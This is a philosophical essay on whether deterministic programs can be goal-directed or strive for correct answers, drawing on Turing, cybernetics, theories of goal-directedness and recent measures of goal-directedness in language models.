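# Whether a deterministic system can strive toward correctness

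## What determinism, randomness and striving toward correctness mean

A deterministic system is one whose present state and input fix its next state and output. The standard example is a digital computer running an ordinary program. Suppose such a program receives the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0 and returns the larger solution, 40.2731 to four decimal places. It returns the same number every time it receives that equation. Is the program trying to get the answer right, or is it only executing instructions?

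The equation comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which describes a machine as "trying to find a solution" to it without defending the word "trying". Someone who objects to the word because the machine is deterministic may mean that the laws of nature fix everything that happens in the machine, that the program fixes what the machine prints, that a competent person could predict what it will print, or that it had no alternative. These are different objections, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

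### Determinism of the world and determinism of a program

Determinism, as a thesis about the world, is the claim that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. "Fixes" here means "logically entails", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, and the state must leave nothing out. In the entry's example, Mary stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star catches her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day or so before it reached her, so the state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she did. Fixing that would require the state of everything within a light-month of her, and fixing the whole future would require the state of all of space.

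Nobody knows whether the world is deterministic in this sense. Quantum mechanics has not settled the question, although many people believe it has done so in favour of chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is normally taken to be deterministic. Chance enters with interpretations that add a random "collapse" when someone makes a measurement. David Bohm's 1952 version has no such chance and fits the same observations as the standard non-relativistic theory, although it has not yet yielded a replacement for the quantum field theories of particle physics. Classical mechanics is also less deterministic than its reputation suggests. John Norton described a dome on which a ball at the top can rest forever or begin to slide at any moment and in any direction, apparently without breaking Newton's laws, though some philosophers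 doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.

A program can be deterministic however physics turns out. Turing described a class of "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another, and gave as his example a wheel with three positions. Each second the wheel clicks round to the next position, unless a lever holds it where it is, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. Two small tables describe the machine exhaustively. One gives the next state for every combination of present state and lever setting, and the other gives the lamp's condition for every state. In symbols, where s is the state, i the input and o the output,

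s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)) and o(t) = g(s(t)).

In a stochastic system, the present state and input determine only the probabilities of the next state or output. A worn wheel, for instance, might advance with probability 0.9 and stick with probability 0.1.

Turing admitted that, strictly speaking, there are no discrete-state machines, because everything really moves continuously. The tables fit the wheel only because small disturbances make no difference to it. In the universe at large, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a computer, a slightly high voltage still counts as a 1 and the error goes no further, so a deterministic program can run in a world that is not deterministic. A computer starts up the same way every time until its hard drive fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists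 who believe in quantum chance readily accept such regularities, since quantum chance has a negligible effect at that scale. They can add that the drive's failure may itself have been a matter of chance. Calling a program deterministic therefore assumes that its hardware works.

Conversely, a system can be stochastic under one description and deterministic under a finer one, and some philosophers have built accounts of choice on that fact. For example, if a coin's state includes only that somebody tossed it by hand, that state fixes only probabilities. Yet the coin lands the same way each time if one controls the starting conditions precisely enough and prevents interference.

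The definition also implies that giving the same answer to the same question is neither necessary nor sufficient for determinism. A deterministic program that counts its past queries may answer a repeated question differently because its state has changed. A stochastic program that gives one answer with probability 0.999 will look constant for a long time.

### Predictability and pseudorandom numbers

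Determinism and predictability are different, but they are easy to confuse, partly because Pierre-Simon Laplace combined them in the most famous statement of determinism. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. No finite being inside the world can do this, and for such beings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

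Its example is an idealised, frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. Newton's laws fix the ball's path, but each collision with the obstacle widens the gap between paths that began almost together, so even a tiny error about the starting direction soon makes a forecast unreliable. The record of the ball's motion looks random if an observer notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the table holds the ball, but not if the observer divides the table into two-centimetre squares and looks ten times a second. Predictability can also exist without determinism. Even if the decay of a radium atom is pure chance, a physicist can predict very accurately what fraction of a large lump will have decayed by a given date.

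Digital machines do not amplify small errors as the billiard table does, but they can still be hard to predict. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. For someone who had the instruction table, predicting the answer would be routine. Determinism is a property of the system itself, so a program can be deterministic even when an observer knows too little to predict it.

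Pseudorandom numbers put this gap to use. They are numbers that a program computes deterministically from a starting value, the seed, and that nevertheless pass statistical tests for randomness. A toy generator shows the principle. Take the current number, multiply it by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder:

x(n+1) = (5 · x(n) + 3) mod 16.

Starting from the seed 7, the generator multiplies each number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The first step gives 38, which leaves 6. The sequence continues 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, and then returns to 7 and repeats. If 8 or more counts as heads, the first eight numbers, including the seed, give tails, tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads. The full cycle has eight of each. This generator is too small to pass as random for long, and a simple test would detect that its odd and even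 numbers alternate. Practical generators work the same way but have far more states and better mixing.

A program's random seed is part of its state or its input. If the program runs again with the same seed, it makes the same "random" choices. A program that takes its seed from the clock behaves differently from run to run, but it is still deterministic because the clock reading is one of its inputs. If the seed comes from physical noise that is truly random, the program and its noise source together form a stochastic system.

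Turing pointed out that observing a computer does not normally reveal whether it has "a random element", an instruction that amounts to throwing a die, because a deterministic machine that uses the digits of π will behave in much the same way. People sometimes described machines with a random element as having free will. Turing would not use the phrase himself, and his comparison with π suggests one reason for caution. If the random element confers free will, then two machines that nobody could tell apart by watching them might differ in whether they have it.

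### Alternatives, and two terms from the free will debate

The remaining complaint against the equation solver was that it had no alternative. Determinism differs from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Fatalism is not true of the solver, because its output depends on the work it does. If the 40 in the equation is changed to 41, the solver returns 41.2666, and if it is interrupted halfway, it returns nothing. This dependence is so exact because the system is deterministic. Determinism does rule out a different output from exactly the same state, input and laws. So the solver could have printed something else in the sense that it would have done so given another equation, but not in the sense that it might have done so with everything the same. Philosophers disagree about which of these senses, if either, matters for choice.

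Predictability does not settle that disagreement. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2024) writes that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he sees no reason to conclude that he isn't choosing.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that it cannot, so if determinism turned out to be true, we would never have had free will (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arguments for incompatibilism*, 2003). Neither view requires an opinion on whether determinism is true. The encyclopedia separates two worries behind the dispute: that under determinism no one is free to do otherwise, and that no one is the ultimate source of their own actions. Many recent authors use both terms for claims about moral responsibility instead, and the encyclopedia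 notes this shift but does not adopt it. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Their answers concern only free will, so an incompatibilist can consistently hold that the equation solver strives for the right answer, and a compatibilist can deny it.

### Four claims about a system

Much of the difficulty lies in the word "trying", which covers claims of very different strength. In increasing order of what they demand of a system, they are:

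1. The system produces correct outputs.
2. The system is goal-directed toward correct outputs.
3. The system acts on beliefs and desires.
4. The system is answerable for what it does.

To be correct, an output only has to meet a standard that determines whether it is right or mistaken, such as truth, logical validity or a designer's specification. Even a program that prints 40.2731 in reply to every question is right about Turing's equation.

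Goal-directed behaviour tends toward an outcome from many starting points and recovers when something disturbs it. The program that always prints the same number does not do this, but a solver may. Dividing Turing's equation by x gives x = 40 + 11/x, so a program can solve it by guessing a value for x, computing 40 + 11/x, and using the result as its next guess. Starting from 1, it gets 51, then 40.2157, then 40.2735, then 40.2731, where it settles. If a fault replaces one of these values with 900, the next three are 40.0122, 40.2749 and 40.2731. Striving toward correctness is goal-directed behaviour whose outcome is meeting a standard of correctness, and the solver strives by this undemanding definition. Whether goals require more, such as feedback from the result or a standard that is the system's own, is disputed.

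Striving does not guarantee success. This solver fails if its first guess is 0, because it then has to divide by zero. People who work hard at an equation often get it wrong. A system can also be right without striving, as the fixed printout shows.

A system that acts on beliefs and desires needs two kinds of states. As List defines them, a belief represents how things are, while a desire represents how they are to be made, or ranks several such outcomes. A chess computer seems to qualify, because it examines the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on some measure. But List observes that we can also describe the computer, without mentioning choice, as a device that maps each board position to a unique next position. He thinks this kind of description works equally well for the chess computer and the thermostat, and that talk of free choice would credit both with more than they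 plausibly have. He concedes in a footnote that there is a possible reply, which is that the description may not have eliminated choice if we need the scoring measure to write down the mapping. That reply seems stronger than its place in a footnote suggests, since the complete mapping for chess would be far too long for anyone to write out position by position.

Something is answerable if others can properly demand reasons from it and give it credit or blame. The clearest case is moral responsibility. List distinguishes this from free will and holds that it also requires a capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack even when they choose freely. A student who must give the class a reason for each step of a proof is answerable in a milder way.

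Determinism might be compatible with some of these claims but not others. The solver is an example of a deterministic system that produces correct outputs and is goal-directed in the undemanding sense, but it isn't evidence for the stronger claims or against them. Some philosophers argue that a belief cannot rest on reasons if prior causes determine it, and some argue that only a being with an undetermined power to act or refrain can act at all. If they are right, a deterministic system could still home in on true answers without believing any of them. Whether determinism excludes striving therefore depends on how much striving involves.

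Correctness may not require determinism. Turing imagined a digital computer that imitates an analogue machine with small errors of its own. When asked for the value of π, it picks at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14. As a way of giving π to two decimal places, this is worse than always answering 3.14, because it is wrong in 45% of cases. But that comparison assumes that the designer already knows the right answer, and the same may not hold for a procedure that has to search for an unknown one.

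The last question is whether randomness supplies anything that a deterministic system lacks. Randomness may bring variety, so that a system does not try the same thing each time. It may bring unpredictability, so that an opponent cannot prepare for the next move. Or it may bring alternatives that the past leaves open. A pseudorandom generator is deterministic, but it provides variety, and it is unpredictable to anyone who cannot work out the seed. If a system does just as well with pseudorandom numbers as with the output of a real chance process, then its gains did not depend on the past leaving alternatives open. Only a benefit that disappeared when pseudorandom numbers replaced real chance would be evidence that determinism had limited the system.

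## Goal-directed behaviour in deterministic systems

The equation solver counted as goal-directed because it reached the same value from different starting points and recovered after a fault. This way of thinking about goals goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again and to apply it to machines and animals in the same sense. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

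### Purpose as control by error

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. It defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relies mostly on examples to clarify the definition. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend toward a final condition. People fire guns for definite purposes, but reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, has its purpose built in.

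Unlike the clock, the torpedo uses negative feedback. The error, or gap between its present state and the goal, controls what it does next, so signals from the target restrain movements that would otherwise go too far. In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, the returning signal adds to the input rather than correcting errors. A frog striking at a fly is a less clear case. It needs to see the fly before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for any signal from the fly to alter it. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such behaviour purposeful but reserved "teleological" for behaviour that the error controls.

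That restriction makes the account compatible with determinism. A homing torpedo responds to signals that have already arrived, so its present state and input are enough to explain its course. Even a cat that runs to where a mouse is going to be works from the mouse's path so far. Teleology was discredited because people took it to involve final causes, which come later than their effects, as if a future hit on the ship had to pull the torpedo toward it. In the notation introduced earlier, the next state is still f(s(t), i(t)), and feedback requires only that f depend on the error. A clock and a homing torpedo can be equally deterministic and differ only in whether an error steers them. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that teleology "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology".

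### Persistence, plasticity and the square root of 2

Over the next two decades Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel turned this idea into a more careful philosophical theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the result in two conditions:

- Plasticity: the system achieves a specific outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
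- Persistence: when a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes compensatory changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance here means something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Neither condition is defined in terms of goals, intentions or wishes, because these philosophers hoped to explain goals in terms of ordinary mechanism. The system's origin is also irrelevant under this theory. A thermostat that came together by accident would still be goal-directed, and a weapon could be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

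Newton's rule for finding the square root of 2 shows both conditions at work. It replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x:

new x = (x + 2/x)/2.

If x is too large then 2/x is too small, so the root lies between them and the average is a sensible next guess. The feedback is easier to see when the same rule is written another way:

new x = x − (x² − 2)/(2x).

The error, x² − 2, is the amount by which the square of the guess misses 2. If the first guess is 1, its square is 1 too small, so the rule adds 0.5 and gives 1.5. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, which is 0.25 too large, so the rule subtracts 0.0833 and gives 1.4167. The next value is 1.4142, and later steps change only decimals further out. Starting from 10, the rule gives 5.1, 2.7461, 1.7372, 1.4442, 1.4145 and 1.4142. If a fault overwrites 1.4167 with 5 during the run that started from 1, the next values are 2.7, 1.7204, 1.4415,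 1.4145 and 1.4142.

Repeatedly replacing a positive guess x with the average of x and 2/x always converges to √2. If x differs from √2 by e, the next guess differs from it by e²/(2x), which is never negative. So after one step the guess is at or above √2, and each later step cuts the remaining error by more than half. Close to the root the error shrinks much faster, because each new error depends on the square of the old one. Starting from 1.5, the errors are roughly 0.086, 0.0025 and 0.000002.

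The program contains the number 2 and a way to compute how far the square of its current guess is from 2, but it does not contain √2. This matters because the program has something like a test for the right answer without having the answer, as does anyone who has to look for one.

A program that only prints 1.4142, like the earlier one that always printed 40.2731, might count as plastic on a loose reading, but it is not persistent. If a fault changes the stored digits to 1.4192, the program prints 1.4192 from then on, because no part of it compares the output with anything. The solver can also fail to recover. If a fault changes its stored 2 to a 3, it settles on 1.7321 and does not return to 1.4142. This is why the definition includes only disturbances within a certain range.

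### Balls and pendulums

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. If someone pushes it partway up again, it returns. A pendulum with some friction behaves the same way. Both seem to satisfy plasticity and persistence, yet few people would call the bottom of the bowl the ball's goal. If the ball does strive for the bottom, we learn very little about the square-root program by calling it goal-directed.

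The 1943 essay's distinction between active and passive behaviour offers a possible reply. In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy, whereas a ball moves on energy from gravity or a push. But the essay also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a bird soaring toward a feeding ground surely has a purpose, so the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test for purpose.

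Nagel replied with a condition of independence, which requires that the variables that together produce the outcome in a goal-directed system be able, within limits, to take their values independently of one another. A room's temperature and the state of its heater meet this condition. A cold room can have the heater on or off, and a thermostat is needed to link the two. A pendulum does not meet the condition, because the laws of mechanics fix the restoring force as soon as the displacement is given. Its return is just what those laws require, with no separate part that compensates.

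Nagel's condition does not conflict with determinism, because it concerns which combinations of values are possible at one moment, not whether those values fix what comes later. Whether the solver meets the condition depends on how one describes the solver. As pure mathematics, the correction (x² − 2)/(2x) is fixed once x is given, just like the pendulum's force. As a machine, the solver has one register that holds the guess and other circuits that compute the correction, and a different program could have made those circuits add any number. I think the second description is the relevant one because the question is about a working program. But someone who considers the ball goal-directed can similarly argue that a bowl of another shape would have produced a different force at the same position. The condition seems to classify systems roughly correctly, but it does not quite explain why the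 boundary belongs where it is.

The biologist Daniel McShea argues instead that the direction comes from outside. On his field theory, a larger field guides a persistent and plastic entity from wherever it happens to be, as a gradient of food in the water guides a bacterium. Because the field extends beyond the entity, it can still direct the entity back after it strays. This explains why persistence and plasticity tend to occur together. The theory does not obviously exclude the ball, which sits within a larger gravitational field and bowl, but a supporter can accept the ball as a very simple case and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The theory fits the solver only by analogy. One can picture the rule as a landscape that slopes toward √2 from every positive number, but the landscape is part of the program and there is no physical field around the guess.

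One reply tries to show that the ball is not goal-directed, while the other can accept that it is. Either way, the solver has a component that computes an error, and the ball does not. If that makes the difference, then feedback matters more to goal-directedness than plasticity and persistence do.

### Goals that are missing, impossible or ambiguous

Israel Scheffler raised a more serious problem in 1963. In Braithwaite's version of the theory, observers ascribe a goal to a kind of system after seeing such systems reach it by various routes. But plenty of behaviour is directed at goals that nobody ever reaches. In Scheffler's example, which Tugby discusses at length, a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse comes out, so the cat has not overcome obstacles to catch one.

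Machines fail in this way too. Rosenblueth and colleagues described one that follows a moving light and swings too far, so that the light then steers it back too strongly, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. They compared it with a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand shakes more and more as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth. The square-root program has an equivalent. Suppose that a programmer drops the divisor 2x and subtracts the whole error:

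new x = x − (x² − 2).

Suppose a program searches for the square root of 2 by repeatedly subtracting the error, x² − 2, from its current guess x. Starting from 1, it moves to 2, then 0, and alternates between 2 and 0 forever, because every correction is in the right direction but too large. If the program subtracts only a quarter of the error, it converges, passing through 1.25, 1.3594 and 1.3974. The two versions differ only in the size of their corrections, so it would be strange to say that only the second has a goal.

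The goal may also not exist. No real number has the square −2, but a programmer can still use Newton's method to search for one. The rule becomes (x − 2/x)/2, and from 1 it gives −0.5, 1.75, 0.3036, −3.1423 and −1.2529. The sequence never settles, because any value it settled on would be a real square root of −2. People have certainly tried for years to complete impossible tasks of this kind, such as squaring the circle with ruler and compasses.

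Once the theory allows for failure, it becomes hard to say which goal a system has failed to reach. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat's crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse and with waiting for a bird. The same difficulty arises with the solver even when it succeeds. If people only start it from positive numbers, its behaviour fits both the goal of finding the positive square root of 2 and the goal of finding any number whose square is 2. A run from −1 counts against the first goal, because the program then goes to −1.4142. But its behaviour also fits the goal of reaching a value that the rule leaves unchanged. No further run can distinguish this goal from the second, because the rule leaves a number unchanged exactly when its square is 2.

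The usual reply is that a system's goal depends on what it would do. The cat has the goal of catching a mouse because, if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. This test works unusually well for a deterministic program, since an engineer can restore the earlier state, change one thing and run the program again, and each change has a single result. Tugby shows that the test is hard to turn into a definition. If the owner would have brought out some salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would have lost interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. One can add that the cat's psychology must stay the same for long enough, but this does not help with a bird of prey that means to kill and systematically only wounds, since its behaviour in every imagined case points to wounding as the goal. Adding "unless an obstacle intervenes" does not help either, because if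 an obstacle is whatever stops the outcome, the definition amounts to the claim that the outcome would occur unless it didn't. The test also attributes too many goals, since a cat waiting for a mouse would also have gone after a bowl of cream.

Impossible goals seem to me a bigger problem for this reply than any of these cases. We can imagine a mouse coming out of the hole, but there is no coherent situation in which −2 has a real square root, so there is nothing the program would have done in that situation.

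Tugby suspects that defining goals by such conditionals is a mistake, though he does not claim to have proved it. He explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems, a kind of disposition or power that explains the conditionals rather than consisting in them. Another option is to require that the system represent its goal internally, which it can do even when it fails to reach the goal. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems hardly seem to represent anything. Programs are an easier case than thermostats because one can read the code. The error term x² + 2 in the hopeless program makes the goal of the search fairly clear, whatever the program outputs. It remains unclear whether that goal belongs to the program or to the programmer.

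None of these difficulties depends on determinism. If chance events in the cat's brain affected its next move, its crouching would be just as ambiguous, and a random search for a real square root of −2 would fail just as a deterministic one would. Scheffler's objection shows that a system's behaviour does not fully settle what its goal is, but it gives no reason to think that only undetermined systems can have goals.

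### Selecting among goals

The solver may still seem to lack something, because it can only pursue the one goal its rule prescribes. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) took autonomy, rather than skill at solving problems, to be what people have in mind when they think of an intelligent creature. In their view, a system is autonomous if it has the right kinds of goals and can select among them, even if it doesn't create new ones. They held that deterministic artefacts and living things can have all the features that lead us to call a system autonomous, although those features make it look nondeterministic.

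On this view the square-root program is goal-directed but not autonomous. A household robot that switches between cleaning, recharging and answering the door, depending on its battery and on what it hears, is closer to being autonomous, though a fixed rule could govern every switch. To a visitor who cannot see the battery level, the robot will seem to decide for itself. What the argument establishes depends on what "select" means. If a system selects a goal when its own evaluation settles which goal it pursues, then deterministic systems can clearly select goals. A philosopher who thinks that selection requires several options to be open, given exactly the same past, will answer that the robot only appears to select. Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition does not refute this objection, but it does shift the burden to the philosopher to explain what the further requirement adds.

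### A score for goal-directedness

Computer scientists have recently tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of only judging whether it has goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

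The calculation needs a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. It also needs a set of reference policies. For every level of success that is possible on U, the set contains the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in all other respects. In this way the observer assumes a degree of competence and nothing more. When there is only one decision, the reference policies have the form

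m(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

where d is the action, s the situation, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β says how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. With n available actions, the score for one decision is

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ].

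E stands for the average over situations and over the actions the system actually takes. For a series of decisions, one adds the terms.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse always moves toward the cheese, its move can be predicted with certainty, so log m is 0. The uniform guess gives log(1/2), or −0.69, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. If the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is log 2, the average of log m is −0.50, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that chooses its direction uniformly at random scores 0.

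| The mouse's policy | Deterministic? | Score for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | Yes | 0.69 |
| Toward the cheese with probability 0.8 | No | 0.19 |
| Either way with probability 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | Yes | 0.69 |
| Always left | Yes | 0 |

The last row is an addition to the original example and follows from the same formula. A mouse that always goes left is fully deterministic, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese does not help to predict its behaviour. A policy scores high when its choices are reliably connected to the goal, and a deterministic policy can have that connection completely or not at all.

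A deterministic mouse would still score 0.19 if a pseudorandom generator decided when it went the wrong way and the observer's description left out the seed, so the lower second score does not depend on chance in the mouse's brain. The measure compares behaviour with a goal at a chosen level of description, regardless of what produces the behaviour.

The mouse that always flees the cheese gets the maximum score because the score reflects how unlikely the result was to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. The unsigned score makes some sense for questions of correctness, because a program that answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would have to track the right answers as closely as one that answered them all correctly.

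They also tested the measure on a small grid world in which an agent must get past a cliff to a goal square while wind sometimes blows it off course. The agent's score fell toward 0 as they made its policy more random. The score of the best policy for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

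MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the measure, which is that the score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 instead of 0 if the utility function rewards going left. In general, if the observer may choose any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward doing what it does. The clock in the 1943 example would be maximally goal-directed toward ticking. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would tell us little. The target has to be something beyond the output, such as whether the answer is true.

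### Ability and its use

A low score on such a measure can mean that a system was not pursuing the goal or that it was no good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they compute it as

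GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random choice.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading contained random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves that error. The researchers tested each model's measuring ability separately by asking it to estimate the height of one block and recording its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured equally well during the main task. With four blocks to choose from, two chosen at random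 make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If a model's measuring ability would have allowed an average of 16.8 centimetres (an invented figure) and its towers averaged 16.2, it would have gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, for a score of about 0.67.

The study had three other main tasks. In the first, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text 20% of the time, which amounts to a direct test of persistence. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks,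 running each task and subtask 30 times. They used 10,000 simulations to estimate each comparison.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, which corresponds to a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on some tasks their scores were not significantly different from 1. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter reduced its performance. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a lasting feature of a model rather than the effect of a particular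 prompt.

These models have since been superseded, so their ranking matters less than the method, which rests on the assumption that a model uses its full ability when given a subtask on its own. The researchers acknowledge that training may also have given the models competing objectives, such as keeping outputs short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those. To test whether long conversations alone explained the decline, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was not the main cause.

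Like the mouse's score, this one does not depend on whether the system is deterministic. It uses average performance, so a deterministic model and a stochastic one with the same averages would receive the same result.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

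Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are puzzles about the mathematics. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about do equally well. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy again does equally well. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may deal with some of the cases. But they point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so the measure cannot distinguish the searching mouse from the wandering one. Scheffler's empty mousehole poses the same problem, and I think Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a purely behavioural score cannot solve it.

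They also raise the familiar objection about granularity. An observer can always add detail to the description of a goal, and the observed behaviour will often fit with or without it. For example, the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour may not show whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. If there are two mice and each one's best move depends on what the other will do, an observer also has to model each mouse's view of the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

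Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not help to identify its goal, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there was enough data for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is weaker than they take it to be, because the classifiers may have missed a difference that is hard to detect in raw weights. Giving the networks a few test items might have revealed the difference at once.

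Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a network's activity while it worked instead of its weights. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI language model, navigate grids of 7 by 7 up to 15 by 15 squares, with some randomness in its choice of moves. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or exchanging start and goal, made no significant difference to performance, which is a kind of plasticity. The model was less steady when the grid contained a useless key as a distraction. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in those grids were toward the key.

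Arghal and colleagues then trained a classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where it placed itself, the goal and the walls. The reconstructed maps were blurry, with about 70% of squares correct. But an average of 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best moves on the reconstructed one. Many failures may therefore have been reasonable steps on a poor map. This sort of evidence is needed to address Scheffler's problem because it bears on what a system was aiming at when it missed. It is far from conclusive, since some bad moves will look good on a blurry map by chance, and the model's moves agreed less well overall with the reconstructed maps than with the true grids. When the researchers altered the internal activity at single layers, the model's choices did not change, so they have not shown that the maps guide its moves.

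Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every one of these measures needs an observer to specify the goal, the possible actions and the level of detail, but I think the result can still be a matter of fact. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and once someone has chosen the frame, there is a fact about how fast the car is going. Once an observer has fixed the cheese as the target and left and right as the options, the mouse that always goes left scores 0, whatever the observer's attitude. However, the measures cannot select the target. They can establish that the square-root program homes in on a number whose square is 2, but not what would make any other number a mistake.

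## What makes an answer correct or mistaken for a system

If a fault changes the 2 stored in the square-root program to a 3, the program settles on 1.7321, and most people would call that a mistake. Yet the machine's state determined every step it took after the fault, just as it had before. This is true of every deterministic machine, so it is hard to see how one could ever err. When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, astronomers conclude that the prediction was wrong, not the planet. Anyone who says the machine was wrong must be comparing its output with something other than what its state made it do.

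### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing discussed this puzzle in 1950 as the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought the objection confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently than its designer intended. The "abstract machines" that philosophers like to discuss are mathematical fictions, incapable of such errors by definition. An error of conclusion can occur only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false equation or English sentence has made an error of conclusion, even if every part is working properly.

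A machine that typed "0 = 1" all day would be an extreme case of error. Turing also considered a machine that draws general conclusions from what it has observed, and he expected any such method to go wrong occasionally. He remarked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English. A program that generalised only from English books might reach the same conclusion with no fault in its circuits.

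A programmer may even want a false output. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions, and perfect arithmetic would give the machine away. A sensible programmer would therefore make it get some sums wrong. Turing noted that a fault in this machine would probably show up as the wrong kind of mistake.

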